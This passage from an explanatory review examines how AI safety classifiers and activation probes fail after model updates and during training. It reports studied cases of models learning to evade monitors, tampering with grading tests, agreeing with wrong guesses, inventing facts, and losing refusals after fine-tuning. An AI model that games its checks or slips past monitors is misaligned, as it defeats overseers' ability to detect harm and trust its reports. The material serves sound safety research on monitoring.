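Resetting the threshold also doesn't restore recall that the probe has lost. After the Mistral update, the reset lowered recall from 79.1% to 35.1%, below the probe's 39.6% on the old model. On a second set of test prompts, recall was 71.3% before the update and 62.6% after the reset. In the other seven tests, it ended close to its old level or higher. The probes in these nine tests had become too strict or stayed within the limits, so the experiment doesn't cover a probe that has become too lax, which is the case that matters most for safety. The lax probe's AUROC barely changed, however, so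 a reset would probably recover much of its recall.

The stored prompts must also resemble the harmless prompts that users now send. Shire and Kim cite concurrent research in which a reset based on a different population of prompts left the flag rate off target.

Live traffic is more current, but it contains an unknown share of harmful prompts. One method moves the threshold so that the probe flags the same share of all traffic as before. When Shire and Kim raised the harmful share from 1% to 5%, the extra harmful prompts pushed the threshold up, which made the probe less sensitive, and recall ended between 20% and 32%.

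A different repair keeps the threshold fixed and adjusts each activation to match the average and spread that the probe was built for. This worked fairly well when the new averages were measured on a set that was half harmful, like the probe's training data. When they were measured on traffic that was 1% harmful, the flag rate was 5 to 24 times its target, and in most tests it was worse than with no repair. Harmless prompts scored well below average in the training data, so shifting mostly harmless traffic to that average raises their scores towards the threshold.

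### Realigning the activations

Moving the threshold can't fix a ranking that the update has damaged. Duan's remedy converts the new model's activations back into the old model's form. The company runs the same unlabelled prompts through both versions, works out a mathematical map from the new activations to the old ones, and applies it before the probe reads them. In the earlier example with two activations, the map would swap the numbers back.

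Duan tested realignment on 216 combinations of model, probe, update and layer. The probe needed repair in 111 of them, and realignment repaired it every time. The probes for personal information had typically lost between 0.13 and 0.15 of AUROC. After realignment they scored between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update. Realignment maps built from mismatched prompts made the probes much worse, so the repair relies on a real correspondence between the two versions of the model.

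The standard for a successful repair was lenient. A probe passed if it recovered half of the lost AUROC or if its AUROC rose above 0.70, so one that had fallen from 0.95 to 0.85 would pass at 0.90. The repair also requires the old model's activations, so the company has to save them or keep the old model available.

Realignment doesn't reliably restore the flag rate either. Shire and Kim tried two kinds of map on their two groups of updates and their own fine-tuned models, testing each kind 27 times. The flag rate missed its target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 tests of the map that can stretch the activations, and in 13 of the 27 tests of the map that can only rotate or reflect them. These probes had lost hardly any AUROC, so the results don't contradict Duan's. But a company that realigns a probe still has to check its flag rate, and may have to reset the threshold.

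### Comparing prompts with fixed examples

In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) tried to make probes less sensitive to updates. They chose several hundred example prompts, which they call anchors, and described every other prompt by the angles between its activations and those of the anchors. The probe receives one angle per anchor, however many activations the model has. If an update rotated all the activations together, the angles would not change.

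The researchers fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models on examples of refusals and tested probes that separate unsafe prompts from safe ones that sound unsafe. With ordinary probes, AUROC fell by an average of 0.048 to 0.098, depending on the model and the update. With probes that combined six layers before measuring angles, it fell by 0.001 to 0.042.

Combining the layers may have helped more than using angles. On the larger model, single-layer angle probes lost between 0.065 and 0.130, more than the ordinary probes did. The ordinary probes also used one layer each, so the comparison doesn't show how well an ordinary probe would do with all six. The tests also gave little support to the idea that prompts and anchors rotate together. The main tests used anchor activations from the old model. Recomputing these with the updated model barely changed the six-layer probes' performance in some tests and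 lowered it in others.

The ordinary probes' losses also complicate Duan's finding that such probes are stable. Both studies used Qwen2.5-7B and the same collection of prompts, but different fine-tuning data. A probe that still works after refusal training on one dataset may therefore fail after refusal training on another.

A probe that uses anchors can also be transferred to a different model, which matters when a company replaces its base system. For detecting unsafe answers to one set of prompts, AUROC was 0.949 on the probe's own model and 0.864 after transfer to another model in the same study. It fell to 0.630 on Gemma-3-12B and 0.575 on GPT-OSS-20B, two newer models from other model families, but these estimates are uncertain because both models gave few unsafe answers.

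In a related test, the probe predicted a model's own judgement of whether its answer was safe. Moving the probe to another model lowered AUROC from 0.998 to 0.890, and recall at a 10% false-positive rate fell further, from 99.5% to 76.0%. The tests on updated models measured only AUROC, so they don't show whether a fixed threshold would have kept the same flag rate.

### Text classifiers and unfamiliar outputs

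Text classifiers don't need repairs of this kind, but a new model can write things that their training data did not cover. In Nakajima and Mizuno's study of machine-written abstracts, fixed detectors missed most of the text from two newer models. Guard models are text classifiers built to detect harmful prompts and answers. Recent tests of them mostly compare different kinds of text instead of one model's outputs before and after an update.

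Reasoning traces, which many models now write before they answer, are one newer kind of text. *ReasoningShield* (2025) found that existing moderation tools struggled with harmful content in these traces. A trace is usually much longer than an answer and may include false starts and contradictions.

In *TRACE*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 18 guard models on prompts and on the traces and final answers of four reasoning models. In one example, a user asked how to hide mace from airport security. The model refused in its final answer, but its trace described methods for doing it. A classifier that checks only the final answer would miss these methods, and users who can see the trace could read them. The table gives F1 scores out of 100.

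| Guard model | Prompts | Reasoning traces | Final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 18 | 75.8 | 66.3 | 70.5 |
| YuFeng-XGuard-8B | 88.3 | 84.3 | 86.1 |
| PolyGuard-8B | 91.2 | 82.6 | 84.2 |
| WildGuard | 86.4 | 59.6 | 69.9 |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 73.1 | 63.1 | 66.0 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 66.5 | 50.7 | 62.9 |

Comparing traces with answers is fairest because about 45% of each were harmful, while 57% of the prompts were, which tends to raise F1. On average, the guard models scored about four points lower on traces than on answers, but WildGuard scored ten points lower and YuFeng-XGuard only two. Even YuFeng-XGuard missed 13.7% of harmful traces and wrongly flagged 15.8% of harmless ones. Llama Guard 4 did worse than its predecessor on all three kinds of text, so replacing an old guard model with a newer one doesn't always help.

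Guard models can also miss more when the text is longer. *LongGuard* (2026) tested guard models on short passages placed inside longer filler text. As the total length grew from about 250 tokens to 32,000, the average recall of six guard models fell by 41 percentage points when the filler was conversation, 35 when it was code and 33 when it was Chinese text.

A model update can therefore lower recall just by making outputs longer. In a hypothetical example, a classifier catches 85% of harmful content in short outputs and 44% in long ones. If 10% of the harmful outputs are long, its overall recall is about 81%. If a new model makes half of them long, recall falls to about 65% and the share of harmful outputs that gets through nearly doubles, although the classifier performs exactly as before on each length.

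Some classifiers handle long transcripts much better than others. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested seven language models as monitors of AI agents, which carry out tasks by using software tools over many turns. When the transcripts were lengthened from 2 turns to 64, two monitors that had been nearly perfect on short transcripts lost up to 39 percentage points and ended barely better than chance. The other five stayed level or improved. The short-transcript scores did not predict which two would fail.

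Stored examples are also less useful for testing a text classifier than for testing a probe. Running old prompts through an updated model gives a probe new activations, so any change in its flag rate is immediately visible. A fixed text classifier will give old outputs the same scores, so a company has to collect and label outputs from the new model to test it.

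## Training a language model with the classifier in the loop

In the updates described so far, training did not reward a language model for getting past the classifier. Developers also train models by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, each answer receives a numerical reward, and training makes the kinds of answer with higher rewards more common. If the reward depends on the classifier's verdict, the resulting selection pressure can favour harmful answers that the classifier misses.

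Developers may put the classifier in the training loop on purpose, by subtracting reward for each answer it flags. They can also do so by accident, if they train the model with the filter switched on and count a blocked answer as a failed task. The filter is then part of the reward.

### How selection pressure works

Suppose a model writes 1,000 answers, of which 50 are harmful, and the classifier always misses the same 5% of them, or 2.5 on average. A harmless answer earns one point. A harmful answer that passes earns two, because it gives the user more of what they asked for, and a blocked answer earns nothing. Each round of training multiplies the frequency of each kind of answer by the points it earns. After n rounds,

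harmful answers that pass, per harmless answer = (2.5 / 950) × 2ⁿ

| Training rounds | Missed harmful answers per 950 harmless ones | Harmful share of what passes | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 0.3% | 95% |
| 1 | 5 | 0.5% | 0% |
| 3 | 20 | 2.1% | 0% |
| 5 | 80 | 7.8% | 0% |
| 10 | 2,560 | 73% | 0% |

Recall collapses because the model no longer produces the harmful answers that the classifier could catch. Real training would remove them more gradually, but recall would eventually fall to the same level. The classifier hasn't changed, and it would still catch 95% of harmful answers in a test set collected from the original model.

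The first round would look like a success to a company that counts only blocked answers, because the filter would have nothing left to block. The total number of harmful answers would fall from 50 in 1,000 to about five, but the number that gets through the filter would double.

Now suppose the classifier still misses 5% of harmful answers, but at random, so that any harmful answer has a one-in-20 chance of passing. A harmful answer then earns two points once in 20 attempts and nothing otherwise, an average of 0.1. Harmful answers become ten times rarer relative to harmless ones in each round, and recall stays at 95%. In general, harmful answers fade if

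g × (1 − r) < 1 − f

where g is the reward for a harmful answer that passes, relative to a harmless one, r is recall and f is the false-positive rate. With g at 2 and few false alarms, any recall above about 50% is enough. With g at 30, even 95% is too low.

A classifier normally gives the same text the same score every time, so its errors are never random in the sense of a coin toss. What matters is whether the missed answers have something in common that the model can learn to reproduce. (A perfect safety filter on a robot has no missed cases for training to favour.)

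### Random and systematic errors

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out the mathematics for random errors. They studied models that learn from an automatic checker, such as a set of tests for computer code, which accepts some wrong answers and rejects some right ones. If p is the share of bad answers, it changes during training at the rate

dp/dt = −η × (J / σ) × p² × (1 − p)²

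where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. J is a measure of the checker's quality, which for a safety wrapper equals recall minus the false-positive rate. Bad answers die out if J is positive, stay at the same level if it is zero and take over if it is negative. The researchers compare the process to natural selection. Their model gives every accepted answer the same reward, so it leaves out the bonus for harmful answers in the example above.

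A small model trained on Python problems with some rewards flipped at random gained or lost accuracy according to the sign of J, as predicted. On this account, random errors change how fast a model learns but not its final accuracy.

The wider evidence fits the theory less well. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of checker errors. In one of them, a Qwen model's score on a mathematics test rose from 4.8% to 72.0% even with the rewards flipped for 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% when all the rewards were correct. A Llama model collapsed with only 30% flipped, where J is 0.4 and the theory predicts slower learning rather than collapse.

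Systematic errors do more damage. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) reports controlled experiments in which two small models learned to add and subtract decimals with a deliberately faulty checker. Random faults delayed learning. A checker that consistently rejected correct answers in English also only delayed it. This checker rejected almost everything at first, but the models adapted to it and then learned the arithmetic.

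Faults that consistently accepted wrong answers were worse. One version of the checker accepted any answer that contained a chosen word. The model got 85.6% of problems right with a perfect checker, but only 64.3% or 0.6% with this one, depending on the word. Egashira and colleagues attribute the difference to whether answers containing the word already tended to be right. If they did, accuracy stopped improving early. If they tended to be wrong, training reinforced their flaws along with the word, and accuracy collapsed.

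The initial error rate did not predict these outcomes. A checker that accepted answers slightly too high or too low caused a plateau. A checker that accepted errors in only one direction made fewer mistakes at the start but led to worse results. For a safety wrapper, accepting a wrong answer corresponds to missing a harmful one. Missed harm is therefore more dangerous during training than false alarms, even if false alarms are far more common.

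Using a perfect checker once every ten steps was enough to overcome a plateau, but preventing a collapse required using it every second step. Even then, the models usually kept producing the answers that the faulty checker wrongly accepted, though they also learned to get the arithmetic right.

### Penalizing a model for cheating

Those faults were artificial. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) tested realistic classifiers against reward hacking, which means earning reward in ways the designers did not intend. They built three tasks in which Qwen3-4B, a small language model, learns to cheat without being prompted to. It could tamper with the tests that graded it in a coding task, earn partial reward by agreeing with a patient's wrong guess in a medical chat, and earn reward for invented facts in a biography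 task. They ran every experiment ten times, each with the training data in a different order.

The researchers' classifiers, which they called monitors, included activation probes and larger language models acting as judges. In the coding task, most runs still ended in reward hacking despite a penalty for each flagged answer, because the models learned to produce outputs that the monitors misjudged.

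A monitor's accuracy before training did not reliably predict how well it would work. To find out why, Wong and colleagues simulated monitors by taking the correct verdicts and flipping some at random. Simulated monitors with 70% or 90% accuracy suppressed cheating at least as well as real monitors of equal or higher accuracy, and the models trained with them learned as much or more.

Expected rewards help to explain this. With the 90% monitor, cheating earned 0.8 points on average and an honest attempt earned about 1.25. The figures are easy to reconstruct if a flag costs three points, the same amount that passing the tests earns. Code that runs earns another half point, and the model solved about 35% of problems honestly when cheating typically took off:

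cheating = 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8

honest attempt = 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25

The same sums give the following rewards for other levels of accuracy.

| Accuracy of a monitor with random errors | Average reward for cheating | Average reward for an honest attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| 80% | 1.10 | 0.95 |
| 70% | 1.40 | 0.65 |
| 50% | 2.00 | 0.05 |

Cheating earns more reward than not cheating once the monitor's accuracy falls below about 82%, so a weak monitor is inadequate even if its errors are random. The 70% monitor did well only compared with real monitors. If a monitor's errors are systematic, its average accuracy hardly matters, because a model that learns a kind of cheating the monitor always misses gets the full 3.5 points every time.

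Before training, four language models were about equally accurate as judges on a fixed set of examples, but the more capable ones lost less accuracy once training began. Models trained under the strongest judge, GLM 5.1, solved 19.4% of test problems honestly, compared with 12.7% for those trained under Qwen3 235B. Letting the judge reason before giving its verdict helped Qwen3 235B but hurt GLM 5.1.

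A company could use a second classifier, kept out of training, to catch the remaining harm, but the evidence that this works is mixed. In three of Wong and colleagues' runs, the accuracy of the judge used in training fell by 43%, and the accuracy of three other judges that the model had never trained against fell by 30% to 34%.

*hacktrace* (2026) reports a better result. It used a simple classifier based on word frequencies to penalize a coding model during training. By step 240, the classifier's AUROC on answers that passed the tests had fallen from 0.96 to 0.14, so it usually rated cheating as less suspicious than honest work. A separate monitor not used in training still flagged 96% of the cheating answers. The two monitors in *hacktrace* worked differently from each other, whereas Wong and colleagues' judges were all language models working from the same prompt. A backup classifier may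 therefore need to work differently from the one used in training, though two studies are limited evidence.

### Monitor designs that worked

Wong and colleagues found several changes that made monitors more effective, including lowering the threshold, which raises recall but also causes more false alarms. Monitors with low recall or small penalties failed because the model could keep cheating despite an occasional penalty. But when the penalty was very large, rising with the monitor's score and weighted twice as heavily as the reward for correct code, 40% of runs ended with the model giving only wrong answers that the monitor scored low.

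With probes, dropping flagged answers from training, which the researchers call screening, worked better than penalizing them. Screening gives the model less information about what the probe detects. It prevented training from distorting the activations that the probe reads, although the model still cheated in some runs. With judges, screening made no difference, but using a more capable judge helped.

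Easier problems also reduced cheating, even without a monitor. All the unmonitored runs on the standard coding problems ended in cheating, compared with 60% on a set with easier problems mixed in, where cheating also started about 70 steps later on average. The difference in expected rewards may explain this. The model initially solved 20% of the standard set honestly and 49% of the easier set. Under a 90% monitor, a 20% solve rate earns 0.8 points per attempt, no more than cheating would, while a 49% rate earns about 1.67.

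The researchers then applied the changes to the other two tasks. In the medical chat, both kinds of monitor reduced agreement with wrong guesses to the level of a model trained without the loophole. In the biography task, an improved judge stopped the model from inventing facts, but an improved probe had little effect. The probe had detected 68% of invented facts in its training data but only about 30% of those that appeared as the model learned to hack.

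Other recent studies suggest that timing and training data also matter. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, found that when cheating takes over depends on more than its initial rate, and varies between repeated runs of the same recipe. Using a simulator, they found orderings of the same training tasks that let models train 96.6% longer before cheating took over. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), a fixed penalty for detected cheating allowed honest performance to recover and keep improving. The penalty also lowered the rate of cheating on a different coding test from 38% to 15%. Removing examples of cheating from the data used before reinforcement learning kept cheating near zero throughout.

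These results come from small models and from tasks whose loopholes the researchers knew in advance. A company that trains against a harm classifier usually doesn't know which harmful answers the classifier misses, so it can't check the true rate as the researchers did. Gupta and Joshi found only seven studies that tested a defence against exploitable errors during reinforcement learning. Of the 46 studies that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family.

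### Steering answers away from the threshold

Ball and Haupt propose changing the reward instead of the classifier to address answers that cluster just below the threshold. Answers cluster there because toning down an answer that already passes adds little reward and may make it less useful.

Their theorem shows why that is the worst place for them. Let t be the classifier's harm score. Suppose that as t rises, the value of showing an answer never increases and the value of blocking it never decreases, and that the threshold is where the two values are equal. The value of the whole system at each score is the larger of the two, so it is lowest at the threshold.

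For example, suppose the score is an accurate probability of harm. The system shows an answer that scores 0.1 and is right to do so 90% of the time, and it blocks an answer that scores 0.9 and is again right 90% of the time. At 0.5, either decision is wrong half the time. Ball and Haupt therefore reward answers for being far from the threshold on either side, a method they call Boundary Guidance:

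reward = u + |t − 0.5|

Here, u is a helpfulness score from a separate model. An answer that the classifier scores at 0.05 or 0.95 gets a bonus of 0.45, and one it scores at 0.5 gets none. Clearly harmful answers get as large a bonus as clearly harmless ones because the filter can reliably block the harmful ones.

The researchers trained four models this way, using Llama Guard 2 as the classifier, and tested each with the filter in place before and after training. GPT-4.1 rated the answers for helpfulness and harmfulness. A helpfulness score of 1 means a worthless answer, and 4 means a complete one. Lower harmfulness scores are better.

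| Model | Helpfulness before | After, full reward | After, classifier only | Harmfulness before | After, full reward | After, classifier only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 2.13 | 2.26 | 1.40 | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.72 | 2.75 | 2.75 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.63 | 2.66 | 2.67 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2.77 | 2.71 | 2.80 | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.05 |

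With the full reward, harmfulness fell in all four models. Helpfulness rose significantly in two and did not change significantly in the others. The three larger models did about as well when the researchers left out u and trained on the classifier alone. But the smallest model lost 34% of its helpfulness because it began to refuse almost everything. On harmless requests, its helpfulness fell from 3.14 to 1.24. The classifier scores a refusal as clearly harmless, so a refusal earns nearly the full bonus however little it helps.

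A weak classifier had a similar effect on a larger model. When the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on ShieldGemma-2B's verdicts alone, harmfulness fell from 0.46 to 0.11, but helpfulness also fell, from 2.99 to 2.10.

Another variant rewarded high harm scores whenever the user's request was harmful, on the theory that the filter would block clearly harmful answers more easily. The models refused less often and wrote more explicit answers, some of which got past the filter. Harmfulness rose in three of the four models, nearly doubling in the largest from 0.14 to 0.27, and helpfulness fell in all four.

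Boundary Guidance also does nothing about harmful answers that the classifier confidently misjudges. If the missed answers in the example of selection pressure all scored 0.05, they would earn almost the full bonus, and training could make them more common. Ball and Haupt acknowledge this limitation. The method helps with errors near the threshold, where the classifier is unsure, and relies on the classifier being right elsewhere.

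The experiments don't measure how strongly ordinary filter avoidance pushes answers towards the threshold, because they compare the trained models with untrained models behind the same filter, not with models trained to avoid it. Ball and Haupt also leave to future work what happens when a company replaces the classifier after training. A model that has learned to stay clear of the old classifier's threshold may still cross the new one's.

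### Over-optimizing a reward model

Researchers studied the same problem earlier in reward models, which predict a person's preference between two answers. Developers use them to train chatbots because asking people to judge every answer would cost too much. A harm classifier in the reward also scores answers in place of people, and a model can over-optimize either one, meaning its score keeps rising while the true quality of its answers stalls or falls.

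In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this. They used a large reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller reward models on its preferences. They then optimized language models against the smaller reward models and scored the results with the large one.

They measured the amount of optimization by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which describes how far a model's output probabilities have moved from their starting point. With d as the square root of this divergence, the true score R followed one of two formulas. For best-of-n sampling, in which the system writes n answers and keeps the one that scores highest,

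R = d × (α − β × d)

and for reinforcement learning,

R = d × (α − β × log d)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model. For example, if α is 1 and β is 0.2, the true score under best-of-n peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 1,400 answers. It falls back to zero when d is 5, while the score from the smaller reward model keeps rising.

Larger reward models and more training data both delayed the decline. Gao and colleagues attributed the decline mainly to extremal effects, in which optimization produces unfamiliar answers that the reward model scores inaccurately. A larger language model did not over-optimize more than a smaller one, but they tested only two sizes. They also warned that the formulas might fail for models capable of deliberately manipulating the reward model.

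Research in 2025 and 2026 has confirmed and extended the general pattern. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that over-optimization also occurs in methods that train directly on people's preferences without a separate reward model. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a study of legal reasoning, a reward based on surface features such as citations and legal vocabulary rose from −0.5 to +1.7 during training, while the true reward stayed near zero.

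Gao and colleagues had not found a clean rule for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They show that the best achievable improvement grows roughly as

gain ∝ √min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the permitted KL divergence. Once K exceeds about log M, further optimization adds no true improvement and risks making answers worse. More data therefore buys little extra room. If the gain were exactly proportional to √log M, 500 times as many comparisons, from 600 to 300,000, would raise it by only about 40%.

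The formula fitted the results well for three sizes of reward model, though in some experiments a formula based on log M itself fitted nearly as well. The experiments selected or reweighted answers that a fixed model had written, so the formula still needs testing in reinforcement learning.

Other work retrains the reward model on the language model's new answers. Gao and colleagues predicted that dividing the same amount of optimization into k rounds, with a fresh reward model for each, would add β × d × log k to the true score. Each extra round would add less than the one before, with the second adding 0.69 × β × d, the third 0.41 × β × d and the fourth 0.29 × β × d.

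Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested four rounds of iterated RLHF with small models. Over-optimization shrank with each round but never disappeared, and for most methods the gains levelled off after the third. The best results came from training the reward model on the data from all rounds together and restarting the language model from its original version each round.

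Continuing from the latest version worked much worse, because a model that had already over-optimized rarely recovered, even with a better reward model. This matters for base systems that developers retrain from the previous version. For their prediction, Gao and colleagues assumed short rounds, each continuing from the last, whereas Wolf and colleagues ran each round long enough for over-optimization to set in.

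*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) reports a less favourable result for renewal in clinical counselling and creative writing, where retraining the reward model on examples of the reward hacking that had emerged did not prevent more of it. The researchers got better answers and could train for longer when they left the reward model in place, added separate penalties for undesirable patterns, and updated those penalties as new patterns appeared during training.

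## Refusals trained into a model and then trained over

Because a trained refusal is stored in the model's weights, later training can alter it directly. That training usually has nothing to do with safety. A bank may fine-tune a model on customer-service transcripts, or a laboratory may train one to solve harder mathematics problems, and the model may then answer requests it used to refuse.

### A thin change on top of old abilities

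In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) used the word "wrapper" for the small change that fine-tuning makes. They trained small models on artificial tasks simple enough to trace inside the model, to test whether fine-tuning removes an ability gained in pretraining (a model's first, long training on general data) or only covers it up.

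In one experiment, a model learned to count letters in a string, nearly always the letter "a". The researchers then fine-tuned it to count "b", using strings that each contained one more "b" than "a". The model could succeed by counting "a" as before and adding one, and it seems to have done that. It stopped giving correct counts of "a", but a probe could still read the number of "a"s from its activations. When the researchers removed between 5 and 15 neurons, the old skill returned and the new one faded. The change was this small only when fine-tuning adjusted the weights gently. Larger adjustments sometimes altered the old ability.

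In a second experiment, the researchers fine-tuned children's-story models to stop writing plot twists. With the most effective method, a classifier found twists in 12% of stories, the same share as for a model that had never seen any. After 30 steps of training on twists, the share rose to 44% or 56%, depending on the fine-tuning settings, compared with 31% for the model that had not seen twists before.

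A refusal is a wrapper in this sense if the model can still write a convincing phishing email and safety training has only added a small change that makes it decline. Jain and colleagues warn that developers could accidentally remove such a wrapper by training the model on an unrelated task. In their experiments, they revived the old behaviour by training on it directly, so the results are better evidence that the wrapper is thin than that accidental removal is likely.

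### Why further training might favour older behaviour

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, offer a theory of why safety training might be the first thing to go. They treat a language model as a file compressor, since a model that predicts a dataset well needs fewer bits to store it. Suppose a model has learned from a large dataset and a small one, and a little new data then disturbs it. They proved that its fit to each old dataset worsens at a rate inversely proportional to the dataset's size:

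loss of fit ∝ 1 / size of dataset

If a model has 10,000 times as much pretraining text as safety data, further training worsens its fit to the safety data roughly 10,000 times as fast as its fit to the pretraining text. Ji and colleagues call this elasticity and compare it to pulling on two springs joined end to end, where the weaker spring stretches further.

The proof assumes a particular statistical pattern in the data, which the researchers name as its main limitation. It also treats the model as having learned from all the data at once, whereas developers train in stages and add safety near the end. In the researchers' experiments, models trained on more safe examples lost their safety faster when they were then trained on unsafe ones. The effect was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining. But unsafe examples directly oppose the earlier training, so these tests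 don't show what harmless data would do. Evidence from ordinary fine-tuning suggests that only some further training weakens refusals, whereas all of it should if the amount of data were all that mattered.

### Refusals before and after ordinary fine-tuning

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) showed early on that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals. They fine-tuned two chat models on Alpaca and Dolly, public collections of everyday instructions with helpful answers, then sent them 330 harmful requests. After one pass through Alpaca, the share of answers that received the most harmful grade rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2-7b-Chat. Dolly had a slightly smaller effect. Larger weight changes and smaller batches of examples generally did more damage, but extra passes through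 the data did not necessarily add to it.

The largest recent test is in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models, using five harmless datasets, and counted how often each version complied with 288 harmful requests. They called refusal weakened if compliance rose by at least ten percentage points, which happened in 84 versions. The table covers six of the models, with 15 LoRA versions of each.

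| Model | Compliance before | After, where refusal weakened | After, where it held | Versions weakened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.7% | 34.0–59.0% | 0.3–1.4% | 9 of 15 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.1% | 23.3–33.7% | 1.4–3.8% | 9 of 15 |
| Ministral-8B | 24.3% | 46.2–91.7% | 21.9–28.1% | 9 of 15 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 7.3% | 18.1–23.6% | 1.7–15.3% | 4 of 15 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 1.0% | 11.8–47.6% | 0.3–8.3% | 10 of 15 |
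| Qwen3-32B | 2.1% | 13.2–21.9% | 0.3–1.0% | 9 of 15 |

The type of data explains most of the difference. Alpaca weakened refusal in all 21 LoRA versions of the seven main models, typically by 22 points. Dolly did so in 18 of 21, and a set of coding instructions in 15. Two narrower datasets, GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and MedQA (medical exam questions), mostly left refusal within a few points of where it started. The exception was OLMo-2-13B, whose compliance rose by 23 to 35 points after GSM8K. Adjusting all the weights instead of a small added set weakened refusal more, with compliance reaching 84.4% in one version of Llama.

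The random seed also affects the result. Cao and colleagues ran each LoRA recipe with three different seeds, and the results for the same model and data differed by up to 26 points. A company that checks one training run may therefore learn little about the next.

Other studies found that training on mathematics did more damage to safety. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that training on GSM8K substantially weakened the safety of Llama-3.1-8B, the same model that held up in Cao and colleagues' tests. *GR-SAP* (Fang, Zhou and Chen, 2026) reports that a Llama 3 model's share of harmful answers on one test rose from 10.5% to 21.5% over 3,000 steps of GSM8K training, and to 22.9% by step 7,000. Cao and colleagues may have missed part of the loss because they trained for only 200 steps and used plainly worded requests, whereas the test in *GR-SAP* uses requests that disguise their purpose.

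### Reasoning training and checkable rewards

Developers also train models to reason at length before they answer. They can have the model imitate written examples of reasoning, or use reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, in which a program tests whether a mathematics answer is right or code works. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods on 1,418 harmful prompts. On average, imitation raised the share of harmful answers by about 25 percentage points, while reinforcement learning lowered it by about three.

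That small improvement comes entirely from one starting model. The table combines the five prompt collections into one rate per model, weighting every prompt equally.

| Starting model | Further training | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Imitation (s1.1) | 9.8% | 44.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Imitation (OpenThinker) | 9.8% | 25.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Checkable rewards, mathematics | 9.8% | 13.8% |
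| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Checkable rewards, mathematics | 14.5% | 16.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Checkable rewards, code | 14.5% | 15.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Checkable rewards, mathematics | 26.0% | 28.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Checkable rewards, mathematics (GRPO method) | 59.8% | 51.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Checkable rewards, mathematics (REINFORCE++ method) | 59.8% | 39.4% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B already gave harmful answers to most of the prompts, so it had few refusals to lose. In the other four cases, reinforcement learning raised the rate of harmful answers by 0.6 to 4.0 points. Reinforcement learning still did far less damage than imitation did to the same 32-billion-parameter model, although the two imitation models learned from different data.

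Cho and colleagues also explain why checkable rewards might spare refusals. This kind of training maximizes the share of correct answers, minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The best solution multiplies the starting probability of each line of reasoning by

exp(g / β)

and rescales the results to add up to one. Here g is the chance that the line of reasoning leads to a correct answer, and β is the strength of the penalty. If safe and unsafe lines of reasoning succeed equally often, the safe share stays the same. For example, suppose a model refuses 95% of the time. If refusals and harmful answers get the same multiplier, it still refuses 95% of the time. If harmful answers get a multiplier twice as large, their share rises from 5% to 0.10 / 1.05, or 9.5%.

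The proof treats each prompt separately, so it doesn't address the main worry about fine-tuning. Training a model on mathematics changes weights that the model also uses to respond to harmful requests, even though no one rewards it for those responses.

Success and safety are also linked whenever breaking a rule helps finish a task. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) describes tasks with checkable rewards and limits on what the model was allowed to do. Before training, the model completed the task within strict limits in 72.9% of attempts. Training on the task reward alone cut this to 25.0%. When the researchers also penalized violations, it rose to 91.7%. Staying within permissions differs from refusing a harmful request, but the result shows that a checkable reward doesn't protect safety by itself.

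### Masked or erased

A model that stops refusing may no longer recognize harmful requests, or it may recognize them and answer anyway. Cao and colleagues tested this with activation probes that they trained on each original model and then applied, unchanged, to its fine-tuned versions. They read the activations at the last token of the user's request and again just before the answer begins, after the few fixed tokens that the chat software adds to hand the turn to the model.

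At the end of the request, the probes separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly in all 138 versions (AUROC of at least 0.9987), even in one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. But just before the answer, harmful and harmless requests were typically only 38% as far apart as in the original model in versions where refusal had weakened, compared with 87% where it had held.

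A request for instructions on robbing a bank shows the pattern. Requests were scored just before the model's answer, on a scale where the average harmless request scores 0 and the average harmful one scores 1. The bank request scored 1.02 in the original Llama model, which refused. After training on GSM8K, it scored 1.01, and the model still refused. After training on Alpaca, it scored 0.52, and the model began to plan the robbery.

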